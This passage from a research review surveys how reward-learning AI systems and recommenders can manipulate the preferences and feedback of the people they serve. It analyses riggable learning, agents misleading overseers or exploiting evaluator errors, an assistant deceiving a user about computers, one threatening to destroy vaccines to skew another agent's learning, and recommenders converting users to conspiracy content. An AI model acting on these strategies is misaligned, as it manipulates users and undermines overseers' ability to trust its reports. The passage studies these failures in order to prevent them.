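The converse isn't true in general. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it earns the point if its side loses instead. Whether or not it presses the switch, the program has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program presses the switch. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, warns that even a process described as having a prior and updating it on evidence can allow manipulation.

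Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same average goals after every history, provided that the set of possible worlds is large enough. In the child's third case, the construction assigns these goals:

- If both parents would say "banker", the goal is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.
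- If both would say "doctor", the goal is the reverse.
- If they would disagree, the goal is half of each.

When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree with her. Averaging the goals for these two cases gives exactly the banker reward, as it should.

This theorem is less reassuring than it sounds. Two processes with the same average goals have the same best policies, so the chess program that loses on purpose also behaves like a system with an uninfluenceable goal. The constructed goals can also be strange, such as one that penalises success in medicine, which no parent asked for. Uninfluenceability stops the system from pushing the answer, but the answer may still be one that nobody wanted.

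Riggable processes have a worse problem. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career follows. A child who knows the parents' answers still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does it.

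They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its goals would make the best policy sacrifice reward in this way. A relabelling swaps each goal for another, preserving weighted averages, and leaves the learning process unchanged. For example, if banking and medicine were equally easy, the child would have no reason to favour one parent, and the flaw would stay hidden until the rewards changed. Good behaviour under one set of rewards therefore doesn't show that a learning process is safe.

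### Pointless questions and convenient answers

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with Q-learning on a small grid. The money is one step north of the starting square, a stethoscope is one step south, the father is one step west, and the mother is two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that has asked neither parent gives each career half the weight in its goal. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared a standard agent, which adopts the first answer it hears, with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is what the mother would say if asked.

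| What the parents would say | Standard agent's best policy | Its score by its own goal | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Ask nobody, take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, then obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
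| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | Ask the father, then obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother even though it can already predict her answer, because only asking her makes banking its whole goal. In the second, it avoids both parents, because either would say "doctor" and the money still counts for half of its goal as long as it doesn't ask. The second result seems the most worrying for recommenders, because a service could similarly profit by never asking a question whose answer it would rather not act on.

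In the third case, the agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects 5.2, but when the parents disagree it pursues the wrong career and gets −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. That figure depends on the experimenters' decision to treat the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the same behaviour would have been correct.

### Asking what the user would have said

The counterfactual agent is an instance of a general method, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If a system must maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't affect what that reward is. If the envelope will be filled an hour from now, the system can write the reward itself. But if its goal is the reward that someone would have written had the system never been switched on, tampering is useless again, because a note the system puts in the envelope gives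 no information about what would otherwise have been there.

To apply this to any learning process, a designer picks a default policy, such as "go straight to the mother". In each possible world, the goal is whatever the original process would have learned under that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) P(R | h),

where the sum is over complete histories. The right-hand side doesn't depend on what the system actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

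This solves the problem only in theory, because somebody has to specify what the user would have said. The music service's designer must choose the default question, and its wording and timing could determine the answer. Once the service has acted differently, nobody can observe the reply the listener would have given, so the service has to rely on a model of the listener. Armstrong and colleagues add that even "asking" and "parent" need definitions a machine can apply.

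*Position* (2026), a paper on which human preferences AI should follow, discusses asking people directly what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. It calls this a real but partial improvement, because people's existing beliefs can still distort their answers.

The most serious practical difficulty is letting people correct the system. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, presumably because the system's behaviour affects whether and how people step in. But designers have good reasons to want corrections. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that fixing an imperfect reward function in advance is clearly not optimal, and suggests updating it continuously as the system interacts with its designer and surroundings. This protects against a badly chosen goal but makes manipulation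 possible again. Operators of commercial recommenders, which retrain on users' responses, have mostly accepted that risk.

### Removing the reward for influence

A designer can also let the system affect people without rewarding it for doing so. The usual tool is a cause-and-effect diagram, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls a causal influence diagram. The diagram can reveal a path from a recommender's actions, through the person, to the recommender's reward.

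Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove such paths from the calculation used to train the system. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as people's political beliefs might be. A path-specific objective counts an action's effect on reward except for the part that passes through the delicate state. To leave that part out, it calculates reward using the delicate state that would have followed a default action.

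Suppose a news service can show a sports story, which the reader clicks with probability 0.5, or a scandal, which the reader clicks with probability 0.4. The scandal also gives the reader a taste for scandal, which raises the chance of a click tomorrow from 0.5 to 0.9. Over both days, sport yields 1.0 expected clicks and scandal yields 1.3, so an ordinary planner shows the scandal. If showing sport is the default, the path-specific objective uses 0.5 as the chance of a click tomorrow, whichever story the service shows today. Sport then scores 1.0 and scandal 0.9, so the service shows sport.

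The designer can estimate the default state by simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how tastes drift on their own, or freezing tastes at their current values. Farquhar and colleagues treat uninfluenceable learning as a special case in which the delicate state is the system's own reward-learning process.

A service with no incentive to change a reader's preferences can still change them. If the reader would click on the scandal with probability 0.6 today, the path-specific service would show it for that reason alone, and the reader would still acquire the taste. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need the delicate state to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Their simulation of content recommendation does not meet this condition. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy, but considerable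 drift remained. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

The system can also take advantage of accidents. In another of their examples, an agent can reach an ice cream quickly only if a person blocking the path is in the river. With the path-specific objective, the agent doesn't deliberately push the person in. But if a random exploratory move pushes the person in, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender built this way wouldn't try to create a taste for scandal, but it would cater to one that its own exploration had created.

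Experiments generally can't measure path-specific effects over several steps, because a reader can't see news of a scandal and also keep the tastes of someone who didn't. Designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They must also decide which parts of a person are delicate, which is an ethical choice.

Work since 2025 has applied the same analysis to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a system on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be later. They prove that the system has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains when such misleading is rewarded. If evaluators' mistakes are random, honest answers may still get the highest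 reward, but a system that learns what causes the mistakes may do better by exploiting them. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw an influence diagram before they act and revise it as they go. This lets outsiders check the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't change the incentives from training.

An incentive to influence people can appear abruptly as a system plans further ahead. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that earns approval each round and can make a person more reliant on its advice. If ε is the fraction of behaviour that follows the advice, then

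next ε = (1 − δ) ε + η (1 − ε),

where η measures how strongly a message builds reliance and δ how fast reliance fades. Building reliance is an investment, so it pays only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best policy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does so in sessions of 16. A safety test on short sessions would miss this completely. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, but doesn't restore what the person has already lost.

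### Several systems learning from the same people

A system may also interfere with what other systems learn. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes two people who each have an AI assistant and want different mixes of two vaccines. Both assistants learn what to make from both people's feedback. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines in order to change what the other assistant learns. The best response for the other assistant's user is then not to give truthful feedback.

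Ward and colleagues propose that assistants assume people want similar things. Suppose an assistant's user values each dose of the first vaccine at θ and each dose of the second at 1 − θ. Making 90 doses of the first is worth 90θ, and making 50 of each is worth 50, so the mixture is better if θ is below 5/9. If the user prefers the first vaccine, the other person prefers the second, and their values of θ differ by less than 1/18, then the user's θ must be below 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9. The assistant can therefore learn from the other person's honest answer that it should make the mixture, and it would lose that information by silencing them.

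In a comment on Ward's post about the paper, Rohin Shah objected that this is at best a temporary solution, because an assistant has no reason to listen once it has learned all it can. Ward had already listed this as a drawback, along with the possibility that the assumption is false. It also seems unlikely that every company in a market with competing recommenders would adopt this solution.

The same post defines an incentive to manipulate as an incentive to influence someone's action in a way that leaves them worse off. One commenter replied that this definition would cover almost all communication with groups, since nearly any message leaves somebody worse off. Ward (2022) also proves that if a manipulator can make people behave in any way, and doesn't care which people behave in which way, people's behaviour reveals nothing about their preferences. An observer who can't rule out such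 manipulation faces the same problem, so one platform's interference could spoil the evidence for every other platform.

### Misleading a user to learn the truth

A system that can't influence the preferences it is learning may still have a reason to deceive its user. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that shares its user's goals but doesn't know them. The user's preferences are fixed, so the assistant can only discover them.

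In one example, a user chooses between two computers for a job. The user cares a lot about whether a machine specialises in graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the processor's brand. Both machines specialise in ordinary processors, so if the assistant displayed them honestly, the user's choice would reveal only the brand preference. The assistant instead makes one look like a graphics machine and uses the user's choice to book the right kind of machine later. The deception serves the user's interests, but it would still count as manipulation under any definition based on secrecy.

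Emmons and colleagues prove that in some cases, the best results require either an assistant that interferes with what the user sees or a user who picks a worse option to send a signal. If both sides can send each other messages freely, the assistant never needs to interfere. In practice, communication takes time and people misunderstand it, so the assistant may still have an incentive to interfere. But for most recommenders, asking an extra question is easy enough that interfering instead would be hard to justify.

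A system can influence someone in order to learn about them without showing them anything false. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that plan a short way ahead and steer people into situations where people's actions reveal more about their goals. A recommender could do the same by suggesting two very different albums instead of two similar ones.

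The problem is simpler if the system can't change the user's preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before the interaction begins, so the assistant can't affect it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) drops that assumption and limits how far preferences may move from the course they would have taken under a baseline policy. If the system's suggestions change what a user wants, a designer who asks what the user would have said must also decide which version of the user to ask.

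## Analyses of what to optimise when preferences change

A person whose preferences change may judge the same recommendation differently before and after the change. If the recommender caused the change, it influenced how its own recommendation was judged. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) concludes that satisfying revealed preferences in this situation shapes people instead of serving them. A designer therefore has to decide whether the system should satisfy the person's old preferences, their new ones or some combination.

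*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight answers to the question of what to optimise when preferences change. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows what a person would want in every state it could bring about, and how its actions move the person between those states. They find that, even when the system knows this, each answer either rewards influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be of much use. They define influence precisely, but leave open which influence counts as manipulation.

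### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the model of Carroll and colleagues, a person's "cognitive state" includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate the system's actions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The reward function for one state also scores what the system does while the person is in other states. Someone can therefore object today to what the system will show them tomorrow, even if they will enjoy it when they see it.

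In the main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state.

| | Score for leaving Bob alone | Score for showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob originally | 10 | −100 |
| Bob once influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the recommender maximises real-time reward, which is the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step in his state at that time. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks do roughly this, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Over two steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. Over any run longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

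According to Carroll and colleagues, saying that Bob is better off because his later satisfaction outweighs his initial dislike assumes that his scores before and after the influence are on the same scale. If the original Bob knew how the system added up the scores, he could block his conversion by scoring exposure at −10,000. The influenced Bob could then raise his own score, and so on without end.

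Maximising real-time reward can even lead a system to choose an action that every version of a person opposes. In another example, a person in one state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and in a second state scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction, but over several steps the system earns the most reward by influencing the person into the second state, where both actions score higher.

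### Why neither long nor short planning is safe

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the person's possible sequences of cognitive states from what they would be if the system did nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

This definition includes side effects. If a system were rewarded only for choosing at random, and random suggestions happened to change people, the objective would create an influence incentive. The cause-and-effect diagrams that Farquhar and colleagues use would not show this incentive, because the change in the person does not affect the reward.

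One theorem concerns a system that maximises real-time reward in a finite, deterministic environment. The person has two possible cognitive states, and one action moves the person permanently from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, every optimal policy changes the person once the planning horizon is long enough. This is because the reward lost in making the change is fixed, whereas the extra reward accumulates with every step.

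Converting Bob can raise the total score even when the benefit per step is tiny. Suppose the conversion is permanent, the original Bob scores being left alone at 10, and the influenced Bob scores exposure at 11. Compared with leaving him alone, converting him lowers the score by 110 on the first step and raises it by 1 on each later step, so it raises the total in any run of more than 111 steps.

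Shortening the horizon does not remove the problem, because clickbait scores well immediately. Suppose, adding illustrative numbers to an example from Carroll and colleagues, that a reader scores real news at 2 and clickbait at 3, but clickbait disappoints them so much that they score the next story at 0, whatever it is. A recommender that maximises only the next score shows clickbait. One that maximises the total over two stories shows news first, because news followed by clickbait totals 5, while clickbait followed by anything totals 3. If the session really ends after two stories, it still shows clickbait second.

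Planning further ahead makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile again. The best horizon may also be hard to find by testing. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence is optimal for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones.

It can be unclear how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would watch during the whole session. Although this looks like one-step planning because the system picks only the next video, Carroll and colleagues point out that repeatedly retraining the system on the results of its own choices would be a standard reinforcement-learning procedure for improving a policy. With accurate predictions and a stable environment, the system would end up with the policy of a long-range planner.

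### Eight answers to whose preferences count

The eight objectives differ in which version of the person scores each step. The last column assumes that Bob starts in his original state and that the run lasts more than two steps.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What goes wrong | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system gains by moving people into states with higher scores | It converts him |
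| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the final person approves | It converts him |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Early preferences become locked in, and the later person may suffer | It leaves him alone |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | The system gives up on improving that course, and may still influence the person | It leaves him alone |
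| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with influence ruled out | Often only inaction remains | It leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system plans badly | It leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | The designer may pick badly, and the system may still push the person away from that version | It depends on the version |
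| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Often only inaction remains | It leaves him alone |

Final reward is the most permissive objective. A system optimising it would convert Bob even in a single step, because he approves as soon as he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. People rate an answer after reading it, so an answer can earn a high rating by flattering or misleading the rater.

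### Judging by the starting preferences

Optimising initial reward can give a system a reason to change a user's preferences, even though the new preferences will not count. The objective works for Bob in his original state. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, the best policy under this objective is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he lost interest, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at the time.

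Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning Bob's preferences from time to time might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy content. Similarly, if a patient initially endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot that maximised initial reward might keep encouraging those patterns, even though the patient would otherwise have come to question them.

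An assistant that maximises initial reward judges outcomes by the preferences a person started with, even if those preferences later change. Dean and Morgenstern's goal, by contrast, is to keep tastes where they started. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become one. He then finds that he hates it and scores each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

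The assistant's first push is perhaps defensible, since Derek knew that he might be unhappy. Continuing once he wants to stop is much harder to defend. The objective also doesn't limit how unhappy he can become, because it does not count his later scores.

### Ruling out influence

Constrained real-time reward adds up the person's scores at each moment, but allows only policies that satisfy

P(sequence of cognitive states | policy) = P(sequence of cognitive states | no action).

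By design, this removes influence on people's preferences. The system can still please people without changing their preferences, for instance by suggesting a faster road to a driver.

The constraint also excludes welcome influence. A language app could not give its user a love of Italian novels. If someone would have become a compulsive gambler without the system, the system could not prevent it, because the constraint preserves the whole natural course of that person's preferences. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, doing nothing is the only policy that satisfies the constraint.

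Natural-shifts reward is less strict because it does not forbid changing the person. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system. Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing, so an assistant optimising this objective also turns him into an unhappy poet.

### Changes that every version of a person accepts

Carroll and colleagues propose a standard that permits some influence without requiring the designer to pick one version of the person. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

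E[ Σ R_θ | policy ] ≥ E[ Σ R_θ | no action ].

Here R_θ is the reward function of the person in state θ, and the sum is over all steps. The condition requires every version of the person to judge the policy at least as good as the system doing nothing. The full objective also requires the policy to be Pareto efficient among those that meet this condition, meaning that no other such policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others.

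The standard generalises an idea from the debate about nudges, which are small changes in how institutions present choices. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people afterwards judge themselves better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have manipulated them into that judgment, and suggested that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends this requirement to a whole policy and to every version of the person that could have resulted.

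At least one unambiguously desirable policy always exists, because policies are compared with inaction, and inaction meets that standard itself. Inaction is the only such policy for Bob, because his original self values three steps of it at 30 and each exposure to conspiracy theories would lower that total by 110. His original self therefore rejects any policy that might show them to him, however much his influenced self would like it.

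In a case with better options, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The standard therefore permits both kinds of persuasion and does not rank them. This seems reasonable if both careers would suit Taylor, but it gives the system a lot of power over someone's life.

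The standard also counts every version of a listener that the system could bring about, even if it never does, so a more persuasive system has more versions to satisfy. If it could turn a listener into someone who hated all recommendations, that hypothetical listener could rule out every suggestion. Carroll and colleagues say that if only inaction meets the standard, that may be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all.

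### Preferences about one's own preferences

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies these scores even to times when she is tired.

Diana's scores are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no rule based only on the scores can do both. One reply is that the model must have left out something relevant. Carroll and colleagues agree that it may have, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice. They also note that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, since she might be right to want some peace.

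What the scores leave out may be how Bob and Diana feel about changing. Ashton and Franklin, who want recommenders to learn such "meta-preferences", argue that cause-and-effect analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They give four combinations:

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
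| Dislikes having this preference | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Diana's dislike of exercise is a guilty hatred if she wishes she enjoyed it. If Bob is glad that conspiracy theories repel him, his dislike of them is a righteous hatred, and the recommender should not try to change it.

Ashton and Franklin distinguish disliking a preference from wanting to lose it. Someone can feel guilty about enjoying bad films and still not want to stop. People also care how their preferences change. They may welcome a change that comes from their own study but resent the same change if someone else engineered it. A recommender can fail people by causing unwanted changes in their preferences, and also by blocking changes they want.

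Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something that would change the user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also tell users what preferences it has inferred. A user who learns that the system has classified them as a fan of 1970s musicals could say that this was an anomaly.

The main weakness of relying on meta-preferences is that they can change too, although they are usually more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, but a chronic illness might change that wish. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could try to change people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with apparent permission. After being influenced, Bob is probably glad to be a conspiracy theorist, so the designer still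 has to decide whether to use his meta-preferences from before or after the influence.

A useful request for consent would also have to describe how months of suggestions might change the user, since a single video rarely changes anyone much. Few recommenders could predict such long-term changes reliably.

Another approach is to consider how a change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgments shift over time, a system should follow legitimate changes but may want to ignore others. It suggests giving more weight to judgments that people reach after deliberating over all the information in front of them. If their preferences are not yet well formed, the system should keep asking. Weighting judgments this way would favour the original Bob if he had thought carefully about conspiracy theories and the influenced Bob had only absorbed them. It would not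 help to choose between them if both had thought equally hard.

### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the premise that systems cannot avoid influencing preferences, so designers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Write θₜ for the person's preferences at step t, π for the system's policy and π₀ for a baseline policy. The gap between them is

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] ),

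where d is some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

B is the budget for total influence and δ is the cap at each step.

Suppose a listener's liking for jazz would stay at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the baseline, but a music service raises it to 0.4 and holds it there. The gap is 0.1 at every step, so a budget of 5 runs out after 50 steps, and the service must then return that liking to 0.3. Any lasting change eventually exhausts a fixed budget, even if the change is small or welcome.

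The formula has two further problems, which seem fixable. The paper presents δ as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures the whole distance from the baseline. With δ at 0.2, the service could raise the listener's liking from 0.3 to 0.5 in one step, but could not raise it to 0.6 over ten years. A speed limit would cap how much the distance can grow in each step.

The formula also compares only average preferences. A news feed equally likely to push a moderate reader to the far left or the far right would leave the average in the middle, and so use none of its budget. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would count this as influence, because it compares the probabilities of each possible course.

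*Constructive Alignment* leaves open what the baseline and the budget should be and who should set them. It says that both questions involve value judgments and that the right baseline depends on the context. In education, for example, the baseline might be a human tutor instead of no teaching. A platform that set its own budget would have an interest in making it generous. Users could reasonably set some limits, such as how far a music service may broaden their taste, but a regulator may be better placed to set limits on political content or gambling.

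The budget is one of five proposed constraints. Another, epistemic integrity, requires that the system not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories would probably give Bob false beliefs, whereas a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. The constraint does not cover moral disagreements, and somebody still has to decide what the facts are.

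A third constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how much the person may regret the interaction at the end. On its own, it would do little to protect Bob, since his influenced self has no regrets.

### Whether any baseline is neutral

Influence budgets, constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability all compare the system with some default, but it is hard to define what doing nothing means for a news feed. *Lecture II* (2024), on how platforms distribute attention, raises the same problem for measuring how much a recommender amplifies content. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing real news as doing nothing, because a feed based on upvotes would probably show it, but they concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

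Changing the baseline can reverse the result. Suppose Bob's platform already shows everyone conspiracy theories at every step, and its designer treats this as the baseline. Once influenced, Bob scores each step with conspiracy theories at 100 and each step without them at −100, so he rejects any policy that shows them less often. Always showing conspiracy theories is then the only unambiguously desirable policy.

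*Constructive Alignment* accepts that even a true absence of intervention is an inadequate baseline when people's preferences already reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. Letting such preferences develop without interference may harm those people or others.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) defines amplification without a reference feed, counting a topic as amplified if users who get little value from it systematically consume it. This definition would identify a service that kept showing conspiracy theories to people who disliked them. But it takes users' values as given, so the amplification would seem to disappear once the service had led those people to like the theories.

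The lack of a neutral baseline is a serious objection to treating any default as automatically acceptable, but a weaker one to using baselines for measurement. A researcher can compare a recommender with several defaults, and if people's preferences end up far from where any of those defaults would have led, the recommender has clearly had an effect. Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution about influence where doing nothing is especially hard to define.

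The choice of baseline also limits what the existence result guarantees. Any default is at least as good as itself, so a music service that must always play something can call one playlist the default and be sure of having an unambiguously desirable policy, even if the playlist is bad for the listener. A stricter test would require a policy to do at least as well as several defaults, but then there may be no acceptable policy. For Bob, every policy is worse than always showing conspiracy theories or worse than never showing them, according to at least one of his selves.

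## Simulations of route advice and news feeds

The proofs about route advice cover one driver at a time, but how long a trip takes depends on what other drivers do. A simulation can include hundreds of drivers who learn while sharing the same roads, and it can measure both the traffic and how often the recommender gives advice that drivers have learned to reject. For route advice, manipulation still has the narrow meaning of knowingly giving such advice. Simulations of news feeds mostly test instead whether a recommender raises its score by changing its users or its audience.

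### Braess's paradox

Braess's paradox is that opening a new road can slow every driver down. Suppose all drivers travel from the same start to the same destination, by an upper or a lower route. Each route has a narrow road, where travel time equals the share of all drivers using it, and a wide road, which always takes 1. If half the drivers take each route, every trip takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

Now a shortcut opens that takes no time and links the two narrow roads, so drivers can use both and avoid the wide ones. While everyone else is evenly split, a trip over the shortcut takes only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Other drivers switch too, until everybody uses the shortcut and both narrow roads carry all the traffic. Every trip then takes 2. Going back to one of the old routes doesn't help, because it now also takes 1 + 1 = 2.

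Crossing is never slower than the other two routes, whatever other drivers do. To produce an even split, a recommender therefore has to keep drivers off a road that each of them is right to prefer. When delays rise linearly with traffic, selfish driving makes the average trip at most a third longer than the best possible traffic pattern would, and this network reaches that limit.

### Steering hundreds of drivers

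Carissimo and colleagues simulated 100 to 900 Q-learning drivers on this network and gave the recommender between 3 and 93 possible signals. In each run the drivers made 10,000 trips and explored less and less, until they always took the road they rated highest. The recommender's target was the even split. It sent drivers up or down whenever a signal could get them to go there. Drivers who would cross regardless of the signal got the one that would make crossing look worst after the trip. Carissimo and colleagues compared this method with random signals and with no signals, and averaged 40 runs of each setting.

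With 93 signals, traffic came very close to the even split, and the method worked for both large and small populations. With only three signals, traffic reached about the same state as it would have without a recommender, but slightly faster. Random signals gave the worst traffic, and with three random signals everybody ended up crossing. This pattern fits the reachability theorems, which show that extra signals let a recommender send drivers to more roads.

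Drivers who learned without a recommender did better than perfectly rational drivers, who would all cross. The fair baseline is therefore learners without a recommender, and a recommender with one signal per road improved little on it in this experiment. The large gains came from using many more signals than roads. Because those signals don't correspond to particular roads, the narrow definition of manipulation doesn't apply to the most effective steering in these runs.

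### What aligned advice costs

In a separate test, Carissimo and colleagues gave 100 drivers one recommendation for each of the three routes and compared two recommenders. One chose the advice that would most improve traffic, while the other gave aligned advice (advice the driver would follow) whenever it could. The drivers learned more slowly than in the main experiment, and the exploration rate stayed fixed during each run.

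When drivers started out willing to follow every recommendation, the unconstrained recommender produced the shortest delays, but much of its advice was misaligned. The other recommender kept alignment high but produced long delays. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that some systems face an unavoidable trade-off between good traffic and aligned advice.

A rough calculation shows how the conflict arises. A driver who hears "up" at first expects going up to take 1.5 and crossing to take 2. If traffic is evenly split, each exploratory crossing takes only about 1. At the test's learning rate of 0.01, the driver comes to prefer crossing after hearing "up" in about 70 such trips, having correctly learned that the advice to go up is bad for them personally. If "cross" is the only advice this driver still follows, the aligned recommender recommends crossing and adds to the congestion, while the unconstrained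 one can give other advice.

The ranking changed when drivers started with misaligned beliefs and explored on more than 8% of trips. The aligned recommender then had the shortest delays and also kept alignment higher. This may be because clever signalling depends on good predictions, and both recommenders assumed that drivers never explore, so the exploration rate was also the rate at which they could mispredict a driver. But the unconstrained recommender still had shorter delays when drivers began by trusting the advice, so prediction errors can't be the whole explanation.

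The conflict also disappears on the original network without the shortcut, where an even split is best for each driver and for traffic overall. Carissimo and colleagues ran ten simulations of 100 drivers making 500 trips each on this network. All the drivers rated both roads at −1.5 and took the upper road when the ratings tied. When they received the same advice every day, they switched roads together.

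Two steps were enough to fix this. If the recommender first tells everyone "down", the ratings tie, so they all go up, hit a jam with a travel time of 2, and lower their rating of going up after hearing "down" to −1.505. From then on they go down when told "down" and up when told "up", so the recommender can split them evenly with fully aligned advice. If it first tells everyone "up" instead, they go up, hit the same jam, and from then on do the opposite of what they are told. The recommender can still split them evenly, but every suggestion is misaligned.

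Both sequences quickly produced the best possible traffic, so honest-looking advice did not make traffic worse on this network. It did require one misaligned suggestion at the start, when the recommender told everyone to go "down" knowing that they would go up.

All these experiments assume that the recommender sees every driver's complete table of ratings. Real services have to estimate how drivers will respond.

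### Estimating whether drivers will comply

A recommender can learn from records of past advice. Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, simulated 200 days of driving on a small grid of streets and trained a model to predict, with about 86% accuracy, whether a driver would follow a given suggestion. The recommender then chose suggestions that brought the expected traffic, allowing for refusals, as close as possible to the best pattern.

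When the recommender learned how likely drivers were to comply, average travel time was within 0.1% of what it achieved when it knew those likelihoods exactly, but only 0.2% shorter than when it assumed that everyone would comply. Nearly all of the benefit came from giving coordinated advice, which cut travel time by about 42% compared with drivers who each chose their own fastest route. Bang and colleagues expect learning compliance to matter more on complex networks with more varied drivers, but their test doesn't show this.

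A recommender that accounts for drivers refusing its advice will give different advice. Suppose the goal is to have 60 of 100 drivers on road A, and each driver follows advice with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the other road. The recommender should then suggest A to about 67 drivers and the other road to the remaining 33, because 0.8 × 67 + 0.2 × 33 is about 60. This isn't manipulative in the narrow sense, since the recommender expects each driver to follow the advice, but it relies on some drivers not following it to reach the intended split.

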